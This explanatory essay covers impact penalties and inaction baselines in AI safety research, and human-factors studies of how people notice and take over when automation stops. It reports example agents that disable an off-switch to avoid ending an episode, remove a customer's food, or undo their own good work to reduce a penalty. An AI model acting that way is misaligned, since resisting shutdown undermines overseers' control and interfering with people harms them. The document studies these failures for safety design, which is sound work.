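# How people respond when an automated system stops acting, and what this means for "the AI does nothing" baselines

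## What an impact penalty assumes when the AI does nothing

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's reward in proportion to how far the system's behaviour moves the world from a comparison state. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers usually write a reward that covers the task and leaves out everything else. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its path. Designers can't list in advance everything the robot should leave undisturbed, so the penalty discourages changes in general.

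An impact penalty needs a baseline to measure change against, and most proposals use the world in which the AI does nothing. That world is easy to picture when a robot is alone in a room, because the robot stands still and the vase stays where it is. It is much harder to picture once people depend on the system. If the software that steers a car does nothing, the result depends on whether the person in the driving seat notices, how fast she takes over, how well she drives and how soon things are back to normal. The baseline therefore includes a forecast of what people will do, and if that forecast is wrong, the penalty is wrong too.

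### The penalised reward

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gather most of the published proposals under one formula:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ·d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the world at a given moment, and R_spec(s) is the reward the designers specified for the task. The baseline b is the state the world would be in if events had followed some default course. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between s and b as a number, and λ, which is zero or larger, is the amount of task reward subtracted per unit of deviation.

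The penalty weight λ has to be large enough to prevent needless damage but small enough to let the AI do its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain that the penalty should outweigh the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the same structure as U = u − μR, with very powerful systems in mind, and doubted that anyone could find the right μ simply by adjusting it. A huge μ gives an AI that does nothing, and a designer who lowers it gradually might go from a useless AI to a dangerous one in a single step.

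Two rules for d come up again and again. Relative reachability, from the study by Krakovna and colleagues, goes through every state x that the world could be in and compares how easily the agent could get there:

d(s, b) = (1/N) · Σ max( reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0 )

N is the number of possible states. The value of reach(s, x) is 1 if the world is already in x, falls towards 0 the longer the agent would need to get there, and is 0 if the agent can't get there. This rule counts only losses, so the penalty is zero if every state is at least as reachable from s as from b. The other rule, attainable utility, takes a set of goals, which can be random, and works out how well the agent could do on each of them from s and from b. It then averages the size of the differences, so it penalizes gains as much as losses. Whether a rule penalizes gains determines what happens when the baseline contains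 a car crash.

### Three versions of doing nothing

Measuring impact against the world as the agent found it works badly, because the world changes without the agent's help, and penalizing all change gives the agent a reason to stop other people from doing things. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small simulated sushi restaurant. With the starting state as the baseline, both of the rules above led the agent to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. The agent left the dish alone when the baseline was inaction, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

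Inaction itself comes in three versions:

- The never-deployed baseline is the world as it would be if nobody had ever put the AI to use.
- The idle-from-start baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had been on the whole time but had done nothing. Papers call it the inaction baseline, or the initial inaction baseline. Formally, one takes the starting state and applies the no-op, the action that stands for doing nothing, at every step up to the present.
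- The stop-now baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had acted as it did until now and then did nothing from the present step on. Papers call it the stepwise inaction baseline. Formally, one applies the no-op from the most recent state.

Suppose a driver joins a motorway at 9:00, accelerates to 110 km/h and hands control to the car's automated system. At 9:20 the system is about to overtake a lorry. How large an impact would overtaking have?

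If the AI had never been deployed, the driver would have been driving since she left home. She would have her hands on the wheel, would have seen the lorry, and might well be about to overtake it herself. Compared with this baseline, the AI's manoeuvre changes very little.

In the idle-from-start world, the driver pressed the button at 9:00 and took her hands off the wheel, and the system did nothing. If she grabbed the wheel at once, she has been driving for twenty minutes by 9:20. Otherwise, the car left its lane and has been wrecked at the roadside since shortly after 9:00. The comparison at 9:20 therefore depends on how she reacted in the first few seconds.

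In the stop-now world, the system drove normally until 9:20 and then quit. The driver has not driven for twenty minutes, and she may be watching the road or reading her messages as the lorry gets closer.

Researchers turned to the stop-now version because of offsetting, an agent's tendency to undo its own good work. In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns 50 points for removing it. The vase breaks in the idle-from-start world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent removed the vase, collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt. On the motorway, if the car would have crashed at 9:00 with the system idle, and if d counts gains, the system is penalised for the driver's good health until the end of the trip.

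With the stop-now baseline, the agent is penalized for each action once, when it takes the action, and can't reduce that penalty by undoing the action later. Alex Turner, who introduced this baseline with two colleagues, notes in *Attainable Utility Preservation* that the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. Designers want this for a robot next to a vase, but it also means that a system that lets go of the wheel of a car at 110 km/h has, by definition, had no impact.

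### A world without the AI and a world with an idle one

Lindner and colleagues distinguish an AI that nobody deployed from one that sits idle, because the mere presence of an agent can influence its surroundings. They note that Armstrong and Levinstein used the never-deployed world as a baseline, while later work used an idle agent. Victoria Krakovna, writing on the forum LessWrong as Vika, called the two analogous in the discussion under her 2020 post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. She argued that if nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

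Armstrong and Levinstein's 2017 paper compares the world given that the AI turned on with the world given that it did not. To make the second world well defined, they imagine a start signal that travels along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the gas blocks it. They also want to put the AI in a box so that people outside cannot see whether it is running. This way, any visible effect would come from the AI's decisions and not from its existence. Without that precaution, they fear that no action would be low-impact, because news that the AI had done something might spread and affect economic policy, philosophy or the further development of AI.

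But people's reactions affect this baseline too. When the gas blocks the signal, the engineers have still built the AI and still expect it to work. Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that these people would start to question their probability estimates and would likely just try turning it on again. They point to some technical fixes but don't discuss the problem further. Their baseline is therefore a world where the launch failed, which differs from a world without the AI. In the motorway example, a driver whose button does not respond is likewise in a different situation from one who owns an ordinary car.

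The right world to compare against depends on what the penalty is for. A regulator who asks how automated driving has affected road safety needs the world with the ordinary car. That comparison is of little use to a control system choosing its next move at 9:20, because the driver has already planned her morning around the automation. She took her hands off the wheel because she believed that something else was steering, and she would have done so even if that belief had been false.

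### Simulating forward with the AI passive

One step of a driving system might last a tenth of a second, in which a car at 110 km/h covers about three metres. If the penalty compares the world after one step of action with the world after one step of inaction, the difference will be close to zero, whatever the system did. Krakovna illustrates this in her post with an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase reaches the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so a one-step comparison never penalizes the agent for breaking it.

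The usual repair is the inaction rollout. The agent simulates forward with itself passive, once from the state after its action and once from the state after a no-op, and the penalty compares the two simulated futures:

- action, no-op, no-op, no-op, …
- no-op, no-op, no-op, no-op, …

The vase breaks only in the future that starts with the drop, so the agent receives the penalty when it drops the vase. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two futures at every later step and give distant steps less weight. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step.

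The size of the penalty can depend on how far ahead the designer chooses to look. In one of Turner's test levels, an off-switch ends the episode after two turns unless the agent disables it. Looking one step ahead showed no difference between disabling the switch now and waiting a turn before disabling it, so the agent disabled the switch and incurred almost no penalty. Comparing "disable, then wait four turns" with "wait five turns" revealed the difference. Turner commented that by inaction we mean more than waiting a millisecond. The length of the rollout also matters in the car example. A very short rollout ends before the driver can do anything, while a one-minute rollout includes either the accident or her preventing it.

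The driver enters through the model that predicts what follows a no-op. Write h for whatever she does during one step: nothing, a glance up, a hand on the wheel, a stab at the brake. Then the probability that a passive system leads from state s to state s′ splits into two parts:

P(s′ | s, no-op) = Σ_h P(h | s) · P(s′ | s, no-op, h)

Engineers have good models of the physics in the factor on the right, which is how a car moves given a certain steering angle and speed. The factor P(h | s) depends on the driver's psychology, and it applies again at every step of the rollout, so its errors accumulate. It only makes sense if s covers the driver's state as well as the car's, including where she is looking and what she believes the system is doing.

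Most papers on impact penalties pass over the model that predicts what happens when the AI does nothing. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) lists a prediction model as one of three things any low-impact AI needs, along with a baseline and an impact measure. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent in their experiments a perfect model of what follows a no-op. This was possible because its world had only a few dozen squares, and the only human was a customer who ate any sushi that reached him. Krakovna later remarked that rollouts need only a partial model of the environment, one that predicts the outcome of the no-op in each state. This is true and makes the computation easier, but where people rely on the AI, the partial model still has to predict how they respond when it does nothing.

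The system goes passive in both rollouts. To calculate the penalty for overtaking, the agent compares a car that it abandons in the overtaking lane with a car that it abandons behind the lorry. If the driver takes over promptly, she drives normally in both futures, and the penalty is almost zero. If she does not, the futures differ by whatever the car hits, though the difference shrinks again if both end in equally bad wrecks. The size of the penalty for a routine lane change therefore depends on a guess about the driver's attention.

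### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that doing nothing is often unsafe. A cleaning robot can safely stop at any time, but a system that has continuous control of something, such as a car on a highway, cannot. They think the problem is worst for the stop-now baseline, because the inaction begins mid-drive. The idle-from-start baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving at the start. They call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that must be solved before impact penalties are usable in such applications. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car about to enter a curve, and extend the objection to any task that requires a sequence of actions and in which a sudden interruption does harm.

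If the baseline includes a crash, the penalty can be too low or too high. Krakovna and colleagues worry that the agent will be careless. On a winding road, the default outcome of a no-op is always a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Turner mentions the opposite complaint, that the agent is penalized at each step for not crashing. Which problem occurs depends on how deviation from the baseline is measured. If only losses count, hardly anything the agent does can be worse than a crash, so the penalty stops restraining it. If gains count too, every second of ordinary driving is treated as an enormous intervention.

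Turner attributes this problem to the rollout rather than to the stop-now baseline. He thinks the rollout needs an appropriate inaction policy, one more sensible than letting go of the controls. He may well be right, but the difficulty then becomes choosing that policy.

Krakovna's driving example shows how hard it is to solve the problem by switching baselines. An agent must drive from A to B along a straight road. Once it has accelerated, the car rolls on at constant speed, and further along there is a red light with a pedestrian on the crossing. Under the stop-now baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision once, when it accelerates, and that penalty is the same whether or not it brakes later. After that, running the light is the default, and braking would probably count as the deviation. Under the idle-from-start baseline, the car never left A and the pedestrian is unharmed,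 so the agent has a reason to stop at the light. But that baseline brings back offsetting, which Krakovna suggests handling through the task reward, for instance by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays whole.

All of these examples assume something about how people respond, and nearly all assume that nobody reacts. When the AI does nothing on the highway, the car crashes because no one takes the wheel. The pedestrian does not jump back. Yet in the handover case of Lindner and colleagues, a competent driver was at the controls a moment before the agent took over, and she is presumably still in her seat. If she takes the wheel back in time, an idle system is roughly as safe as an ordinary car and most of the objection no longer applies; otherwise, it applies in full. Armstrong and Levinstein, whose engineers simply try the switch again, instead assume a quick and sensible response,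 but neither assumption comes with any data.

### "Comatose" drivers and the driver who never left the garage

Earlier in 2020, Krakovna had argued about traffic with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, in a discussion of what it means for someone to have an impact on you. This took place in the comments under *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode on which Shah was a guest. Krakovna proposed the stop-now comparison and illustrated it with a bus ride on which one passenger steps on your foot and another steals your wallet. Under this comparison, you find the foot-stepper's impact by imagining that he does nothing while the thief carries on as before.

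Shah replied with the example of other drivers. On the stop-now view, he said, you measure their impact against a world in which they are all "going comatose". That world is full of accidents and you are stuck in an enormous jam, so the other drivers constantly have a huge impact on you just by continuing to drive. He suggested measuring impact against what people expected the agent to do instead. You expect other drivers to drive normally, so normal driving has about zero impact, while a driver passing out at the wheel has a large impact.

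Krakovna agreed that the stop-now version has problems and fell back on the initial inaction baseline, in which the other driver never leaves the garage. Shah objected that a reinforcement learning episode has a beginning, but it is unclear when a human's inaction should start. He also pointed out that if nobody ever leaves the garage, the roads are always empty, so under this baseline you should constantly feel the impact of being unable to drive at 120 mph.

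The car also stays in the garage only because Krakovna started the episode there. If the episode begins on the motorway, at the moment of handover, the idle-from-start driver does as little as the stop-now driver, only twenty minutes earlier. The world in which the car stays in the garage is closer to the never-deployed baseline.

Her objections to the expected-behaviour baseline seem strong on implementation. Like any counterfactual, it has to be modelled, in this case by working out how the world would have gone if it had gone as expected. It also needs a lot of information from people, which is subjective and hard to extract, and people often have conflicting expectations. Shah agreed that he saw no clear way to turn it into code. He had offered it as an account of what people would call impactful and did not claim that it would make a good penalty for preventing catastrophes, though he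 maintained that the driving case counts against the stop-now baseline for that purpose too. His proposal does have one advantage for systems that people depend on. Dependence is largely a matter of expectation, and his is the only baseline in the exchange that counts it as an impact on users when a system abruptly stops serving them.

In July, a commenter on Krakovna's post, adamShimi, raised a related complaint. He pointed out that the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes, as with the pedestrian, what should not, and asked whether an impact measure should rate the baseline itself. Krakovna answered that the baseline is meant to capture "what happens by default", not what should happen, so that effects the agent did not cause can be filtered out. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each new environment, which impact measures try to avoid.

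This division of labour is reasonable, but unlike a standard of what should happen, a description of what happens by default can be false. When the default includes a driver, a nurse or a group of programmers, the description is a prediction about how they behave when their tool stops acting.

### What a forecast of the human response needs

An inaction rollout that includes people needs at least four quantities. The first is the probability that someone notices the system has stopped, which for the driver at 9:20 means noticing before the lorry makes it obvious. The second is the time until takeover, when a person resumes a task that an automated system was performing. Simulator studies have measured takeover times extensively, and these times matter relative to the time left before harm becomes unavoidable. The third is how well the person performs the task after taking over. If a driver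 takes over by wrenching the wheel across two lanes, a model that simply treats her as in control from that moment will get the next ten seconds wrong. The fourth is how long it takes until the task is going as well as it would have gone without the stop, if it ever does.

Two conditions that arise before the system stops can make these numbers worse. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes call for, and it mainly makes people less likely to notice that the system has stopped. A person is out of the loop when she has lost track of a process because a machine was running it. She may look up the instant the system stops and still not know which lane she is in or how fast the lorry is going, so she responds more slowly and less well even though she noticed.

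All four quantities also depend on how the system stops. In an announced stop, the system alerts the people who rely on it, for example with a takeover request, which tells the person to resume control. In a silent stop, it gives no signal. The formal definitions do not distinguish the two. Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, while Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as an output that counts as doing nothing. In a gridworld, switching the agent off and having it output nothing have the same effect. In a car, switching the system off would normally set off a chime and a dashboard warning, whereas a system that stays on but sends no steering commands may leave the display unchanged. The driver at 9:20 hears an alarm in the first case and drifts towards the lorry in the second, so whoever writes the rollout has to decide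 which kind of stop the baseline uses.

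## Watching an automated system: experiments on noticed and missed failures

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test using a clock whose single hand moved in small, regular jumps. Occasionally the hand jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteer watching had to press a key. The double jumps were easy to see, and the volunteers had no other task. In the results Mackworth published in 1948, they still missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

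Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, people who rely on an automated system have a machine monitoring for them. They also usually have other work to do, since freeing people for other work is a common reason to automate. Both differences affect whether they notice when the machine stops.

### A machine that watches the gauges

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the classic experiments on whether people notice automation failures, in which 40 people flew a simple simulation on a PC (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had already described the set-up in detail, with results from 24 adults (*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 1992).

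The screen showed three tasks at once. In one window, the participant used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre. In another, she kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off. The third window showed four temperature and pressure gauges, which the computer monitored. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle of its gauge. If the computer detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected the pointer within four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

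Each time the computer missed a fault, it briefly stopped doing its job, and the screen looked the same as when there was nothing to correct.

The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the circle and the fuel, because the gauges were automated. They also said the automation was not completely reliable, so participants had to catch whatever it missed. For half of the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some of them, and 9 of the 16 for the others. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both halves therefore had about the same number of missed faults overall, but in different patterns.

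In the first ten minutes, the two groups did about equally well. From the second block onwards, the people with the fluctuating computer caught significantly more of its misses, and after the fourth block they were catching over 80 per cent. The people with the steady computer continued to catch few. Parasuraman and colleagues report that the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes under automation.

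Several ordinary explanations do not account for the gap. Both groups had detected faults well when they did the whole job by hand. The people with the fluctuating computer detected faults better without doing any worse at steering or fuel management. The people with the steady computer were less likely to notice a fault, but those who did notice reacted just as quickly.

When the computer's reliability stayed constant, the level of reliability made no detectable difference to how well people monitored it. People watched a computer that missed seven faults in ten minutes no better than one that missed two. The 1992 report calls this somewhat surprising. With only six people at each level, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference, so I would not conclude that reliability is irrelevant.

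For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters shut the automation off entirely, leaving participants to correct all sixteen faults in each block. This is the closest these experiments come to an AI that does nothing. People who had worked with the steady computer improved, but they still did not reach the level of the other group. A forecast that assumed users would either notice nothing or take over fully would have been wrong about both groups.

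In another experiment in the 1993 paper, people only had to watch the gauges. They detected the computer's misses very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability was steady. The gauges were no harder to read when people also had to steer a circle, so people failed to notice the misses because of the competing work.

A separate study in the 1992 report had a more encouraging result. In it, 24 young adults did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for ten minutes, and then took it back, repeating this cycle four times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no evidence that people did a task worse after getting it back than before they gave it up. These participants knew when the automated phase ended, as in an announced stop, and they had been away from the task for only ten minutes. The groups were small here too, but the contrast suggests that the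 trouble in the gauge experiment came from not noticing the failure rather than from forgetting how to do the task. The study did not test whether people lose skill over months.

### A machine that fails once

A computer that misses two faults every ten minutes is far less reliable than most automation people use at work, and its users often see it fail. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman published an experiment closer to real use, in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session, either early or late. Among people who also had to steer and manage fuel, fewer caught the failure when it came late.

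This design gives only one observation per person, a hit or a miss, so it can't measure anyone's detection rate precisely. Its advantage is that nobody has learned from an earlier failure in the same session. A stop-now baseline usually involves the same kind of event, in which a system that has worked all morning does nothing for the first time.

But when a failure comes late, the participant has both worked for longer and gone longer without having to do anything about the automation. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate these two factors. Twelve people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. They watched its altitude, speed, heading and flaps, and whenever one of these changed significantly, they had to judge whether the change followed a rule. The wait between changes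 ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and longer waits were progressively rarer, so people could not infer from a long wait that a change was due.

People reacted more slowly after longer waits, in an analysis that controlled for how far into the session they were. The eye-tracking data suggest that long waits and time in the session affect people through separate processes. People explored the screen less in both cases, but blinks, eyelid opening and other eye-movement measures differed between the two. A person can thus be fresh and still disengaged because nothing has required her attention for a while. The evidence comes from twelve people in their twenties and early thirties and from waits of at most a minute and a half, so it is a poor guide to the size of the effect when a car has driven itself without trouble for six months.

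### Depleted attention or sensible allocation

One explanation of missed failures is that sustained monitoring tires people by using up a limited supply of attention, so detection falls as the supply runs down. This fits the results of Mackworth's clock experiment well. Fatigue may also have contributed to missed failures in the gauge experiment, but it can't explain why people with the fluctuating computer got better over the first few blocks and the other group did not. Both groups did the same three jobs for the same length of time.

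The other explanation is that people put their attention where it is most useful. The circle drifts whenever the participant looks away from it, while the computer catches most of the faults on the gauges. Suppose one glance is enough to see any fault on the four gauges. To catch every fault within its ten seconds, the participant has to glance at least every ten seconds, or 60 times in a ten-minute block. If the computer catches 14 faults out of 16, those 60 glances find two that it missed. If she looks only every 30 seconds, she will catch about a third of the missed faults and have much more time for flying. She may therefore miss faults because she is dividing her attention sensibly, not because she is complacent.

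Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued around 2000 that a missed failure doesn't by itself show that a person was complacent. Even an ideal observer with several things to watch will miss some signals, because no one can look everywhere at once. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often an ideal observer would look, given how often faults occur and how serious they are, and then show that the real person looked less often.

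The objection is correct, so detection rates alone cannot fully justify the title of the 1993 paper. But the results are also hard to explain as ideal allocation of attention. A sensible observer would look more often at a computer that misses seven faults per block than at one that misses two, and so would catch a larger share of the misses. The participants with steady computers showed no such difference. They could apparently also have caught many more faults without flying any worse, since the other group did.

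The researchers' own hypothesis came from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it in some context, and that the view hardens each time the device behaves in the same way. People's first impression of a computer would therefore settle if its reliability stayed constant, but not if it kept changing. The hypothesis predicted the main result, including that the groups would start level and then diverge. But it describes the pattern more than it explains it, because the experiment did not measure what participants believed about the computer.

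These explanations have different consequences for a baseline. If people allocate attention sensibly, they should look more often when the stakes rise, and a forecast based on a computer game will underestimate how often they notice failures on a motorway. If their attention is exhausted, higher stakes may not help much. If they formed a fixed opinion of the device in the first week, neither higher stakes nor rest will make much difference until it does something unexpected.

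### Does more automation make failures worse?

The computer in the gauge experiment both found the faults and corrected them. It could instead have highlighted a suspicious gauge and left the decision to the person. Researchers say these two designs differ in their degree of automation. They divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher if the machine does more of the work at a given stage or takes over later stages.

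According to a popular hypothesis, a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. Supporters call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the hypothesis with a meta-analysis that Wickens and Onnasch had published with two colleagues in 2014. It covered 18 studies, which used very different tasks and seldom reported effect sizes. The four researchers therefore ranked the conditions within each study and scored whether performance rose or fell with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to +1.

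While the automation worked, the average correlation with performance was +0.51. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34. Nine studies contributed to that second average, and five of them showed a decline. The trade-off seemed much sharper when automation moved from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. In studies that covered this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure rests on two experiments, because the other four studies in the group did not report how people performed after a breakdown.

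Nearly all the participants in the 18 studies were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports a test with professionals. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different degrees of computer support. With more automation, the crews were no worse at handling failures. They also had a better grasp of what the plant was doing (situation awareness), whereas the lumberjack hypothesis predicts a worse one. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the hypothesis is of little use to people who design complex systems.

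Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 with five objections. The most important one for an inaction baseline is that the automation did not fail. It was a computerised procedure system that helped the crew test the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept running in the failure scenario, when a valve did not close. The crews still had its help, so it is unsurprising that a more capable version did them no harm.

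They make four other objections. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance during failures. It measured situation awareness by asking operators which plant parameters were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a real decline. Finally, operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but the original paper discounted these reports because the operators' performance showed no such effect. I find this last objection the weakest, since the dispute is about what crews do when something breaks.

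Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that in a complex control environment, perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. This result has the same limitation as the nuclear study, because it covers disruptions to the work, whereas a baseline has to predict what happens when people lose the automation itself.

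A larger experiment, though again with students, has since given the hypothesis some support. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 people directed simulated air traffic in three half-hour scenarios. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the participant decided whether the aircraft would come too close and what to do. For the other half, the automation itself instructed one aircraft to climb. Both versions dealt with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. The screen still showed the automation as active when it missed a conflict, so these failures were silent too.

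People whose automation only highlighted aircraft were faster to resolve the conflicts it missed. Griffiths and colleagues also asked everyone every three minutes about their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation. In both groups, people resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they felt busier or more tired than usual. They resolved more when they trusted the automation more than usual, although we would expect the opposite if trust simply made people complacent. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people responded more slowly as their trust rose. It is therefore too early to assume in a baseline model that trust always improves or always worsens people's responses.

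Jamieson and Skraaning also raise a more basic objection in a reply to another critic. They argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones because their behaviour is emergent and essentially unpredictable. They therefore doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in complex systems, and would rather study these systems case by case and extract design principles. If they are right, an inaction rollout for a power plant depends on a kind of prediction that is impractical. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether their model applies to real workplaces.

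The question is equally open for the AI systems that most people now use. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) notes that generative AI automates all four stages at once and has nearly a billion users. The commentary adds that the classical effects were established only in trained operators working within bounded domains. Some of those operators had little training, since participants in the gauge experiment practised for only ten minutes. But they knew that watching the gauges was part of their job and what a failure would look like. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract may not know that they need to check the summary, or what a failure would look like.

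### What the forecast has to include

The rollout in the motorway example needs the probability that the driver notices at 9:20 that nothing is steering. The simplest model would use a single number, perhaps the average from a large study. The experiments show that this is inadequate, because the same person with the same display can catch most failures or miss most of them. At a minimum, the probability should depend on three things:

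P(notice) = f(r, c, τ)

Here r is how reliable the system has been in the user's experience, c is her competing work, and τ is the time since the system last failed or otherwise needed her.

The evidence is strongest for c, because the drop in detection came when people also had to fly. A driving system with a camera on the driver can estimate c, but a text-based assistant usually has no information about what else its user is doing and would have to use an average over very different situations.

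The record r matters too, but the gauge experiment tested only reliabilities between 56 and 88 per cent, and within that range steady reliability did more harm than high reliability. Commercial systems are far more reliable than this. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could still limit performance when a system that is at least 99 per cent reliable fails completely, which is plausible but an extrapolation. If it is right, a system's good behaviour changes its own baseline, because the longer it works without a fault, the less its user watches it and the worse the outcome if it suddenly does nothing. Under a penalty that counts gains as well as losses, a driving system would then incur a larger penalty for keeping the car on the road after a year of perfect service than in its first week.

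The two baselines that use an idle AI also differ in the time τ. When the idle-from-start inaction begins at 9:00, the driver has just been driving herself. When the stop-now inaction begins at 9:20, she has not had to act for twenty minutes. She is probably more likely to notice the stop at 9:00, although a driver who has used the system every day for a year may be in the habit of relying on it even then.

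It is hard to estimate from records of ordinary use how likely a person is to notice a fault, because a good machine catches most faults whether or not the person is attentive. Suppose the machine catches a share R of faults and the person catches a share q of the rest. Together they catch R + (1 − R)q. With R = 0.875, the total is 97.5 per cent for an attentive person (q = 0.8) and about 91 per cent for an inattentive one (q = 0.3), so the two look much alike in the records. If the machine stops and q stays the same, the totals fall to 80 and 30 per cent.

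In practice q changes, because people start to pay attention once they realise the machine has stopped. But a user who notices one missed fault may still expect the machine to catch later ones. If it normally misses one fault in eight, and its misses are independent, three misses in a row happen by chance only once in 512 tries, so an observant user should soon suspect it has stopped. If it normally misses seven in sixteen, three in a row happen by chance about once in twelve, and she may think it is performing as usual. A rollout should therefore track what the user believes about the machine as well as whether she saw the last fault. It also needs a separate estimate of what she does next, since some drivers watch a hazard approach and still do not act.

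## Taking back the wheel on request: driving simulator studies

In the gauge experiment, people missed faults because nothing drew their eyes to the gauges. A takeover request solves much of that problem by sounding a tone in the car, so researchers have concentrated on what the driver does next. They usually measure takeover time, which runs from the request, or from the critical event if the car makes no request, to the driver's first intervention. They compare it with the time budget, which is the time the driver has before harm becomes unavoidable.

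Most of these studies concern what SAE International, an engineers' association, calls Level 3 automation. A Level 3 system drives and monitors the road, and the driver may do other things until it signals her to take over. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

### A standard takeover experiment

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reported an experiment whose measurements many later studies adopted. Thirty-two BMW employees took turns in a full-size car body on a moving platform, with the road projected around them. In a practice drive, they learned how to switch the automation on and off and what a takeover request looked and sounded like.

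The car then drove them along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it signalled them to take over. To keep their attention off the road, the researchers gave them a scored visual search game in 30-second bursts. Half played on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console.

After about 14 minutes, while the driver was busy with the game, the car in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident in the driver's own lane. A tone sounded at that moment and an icon lit up on the instrument panel. The accident was 5 seconds away for half of the drivers and 7 seconds away for the others. The middle lane was free, so they could either brake to a halt or steer around the accident. A second group drove the same road by hand and got no warning tone.

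Gold and colleagues counted an intervention once the driver had turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal through 10 per cent of its travel. By that standard, drivers given 5 seconds of warning braked after 2.06 seconds on average, and drivers given 7 seconds braked after 3.10. They began steering after 2.27 and 3.65 seconds respectively. Because drivers with more warning started braking later, the two extra seconds gave them only about one more second in which to brake.

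People who had been driving by hand reacted in roughly half the time of drivers who had just left the automation, and manoeuvred much more gently. With 5 seconds to the wreck, their peak acceleration averaged 2.9 m/s², against 6.8 m/s² for the drivers leaving automation. With 7 seconds, the averages were 1.8 and 5.7 m/s². Even with the longer warning, drivers leaving automation manoeuvred more sharply than manual drivers did with the shorter one. Only a minority of the drivers leaving automation looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, though the lane happened to be empty.

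The groups were small, with 28 people in the automated condition and 13 in the manual one after exclusions. Five of those 13 had the 5-second warning. The difference in peak acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant, so the finding that a shorter warning leads to worse driving rests mainly on how drivers with the 5-second warning behaved. They braked more often and checked their mirrors less, and three of them stopped completely without good reason or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

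### When nothing is in the way

Many handovers are less urgent. A car that can drive itself only on motorways has to return control before every exit, and the exit is predictable miles in advance. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied this kind of handover with 26 drivers, who either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), the drivers were aged 20 to 52 and the simulated car was travelling at 70 mph.

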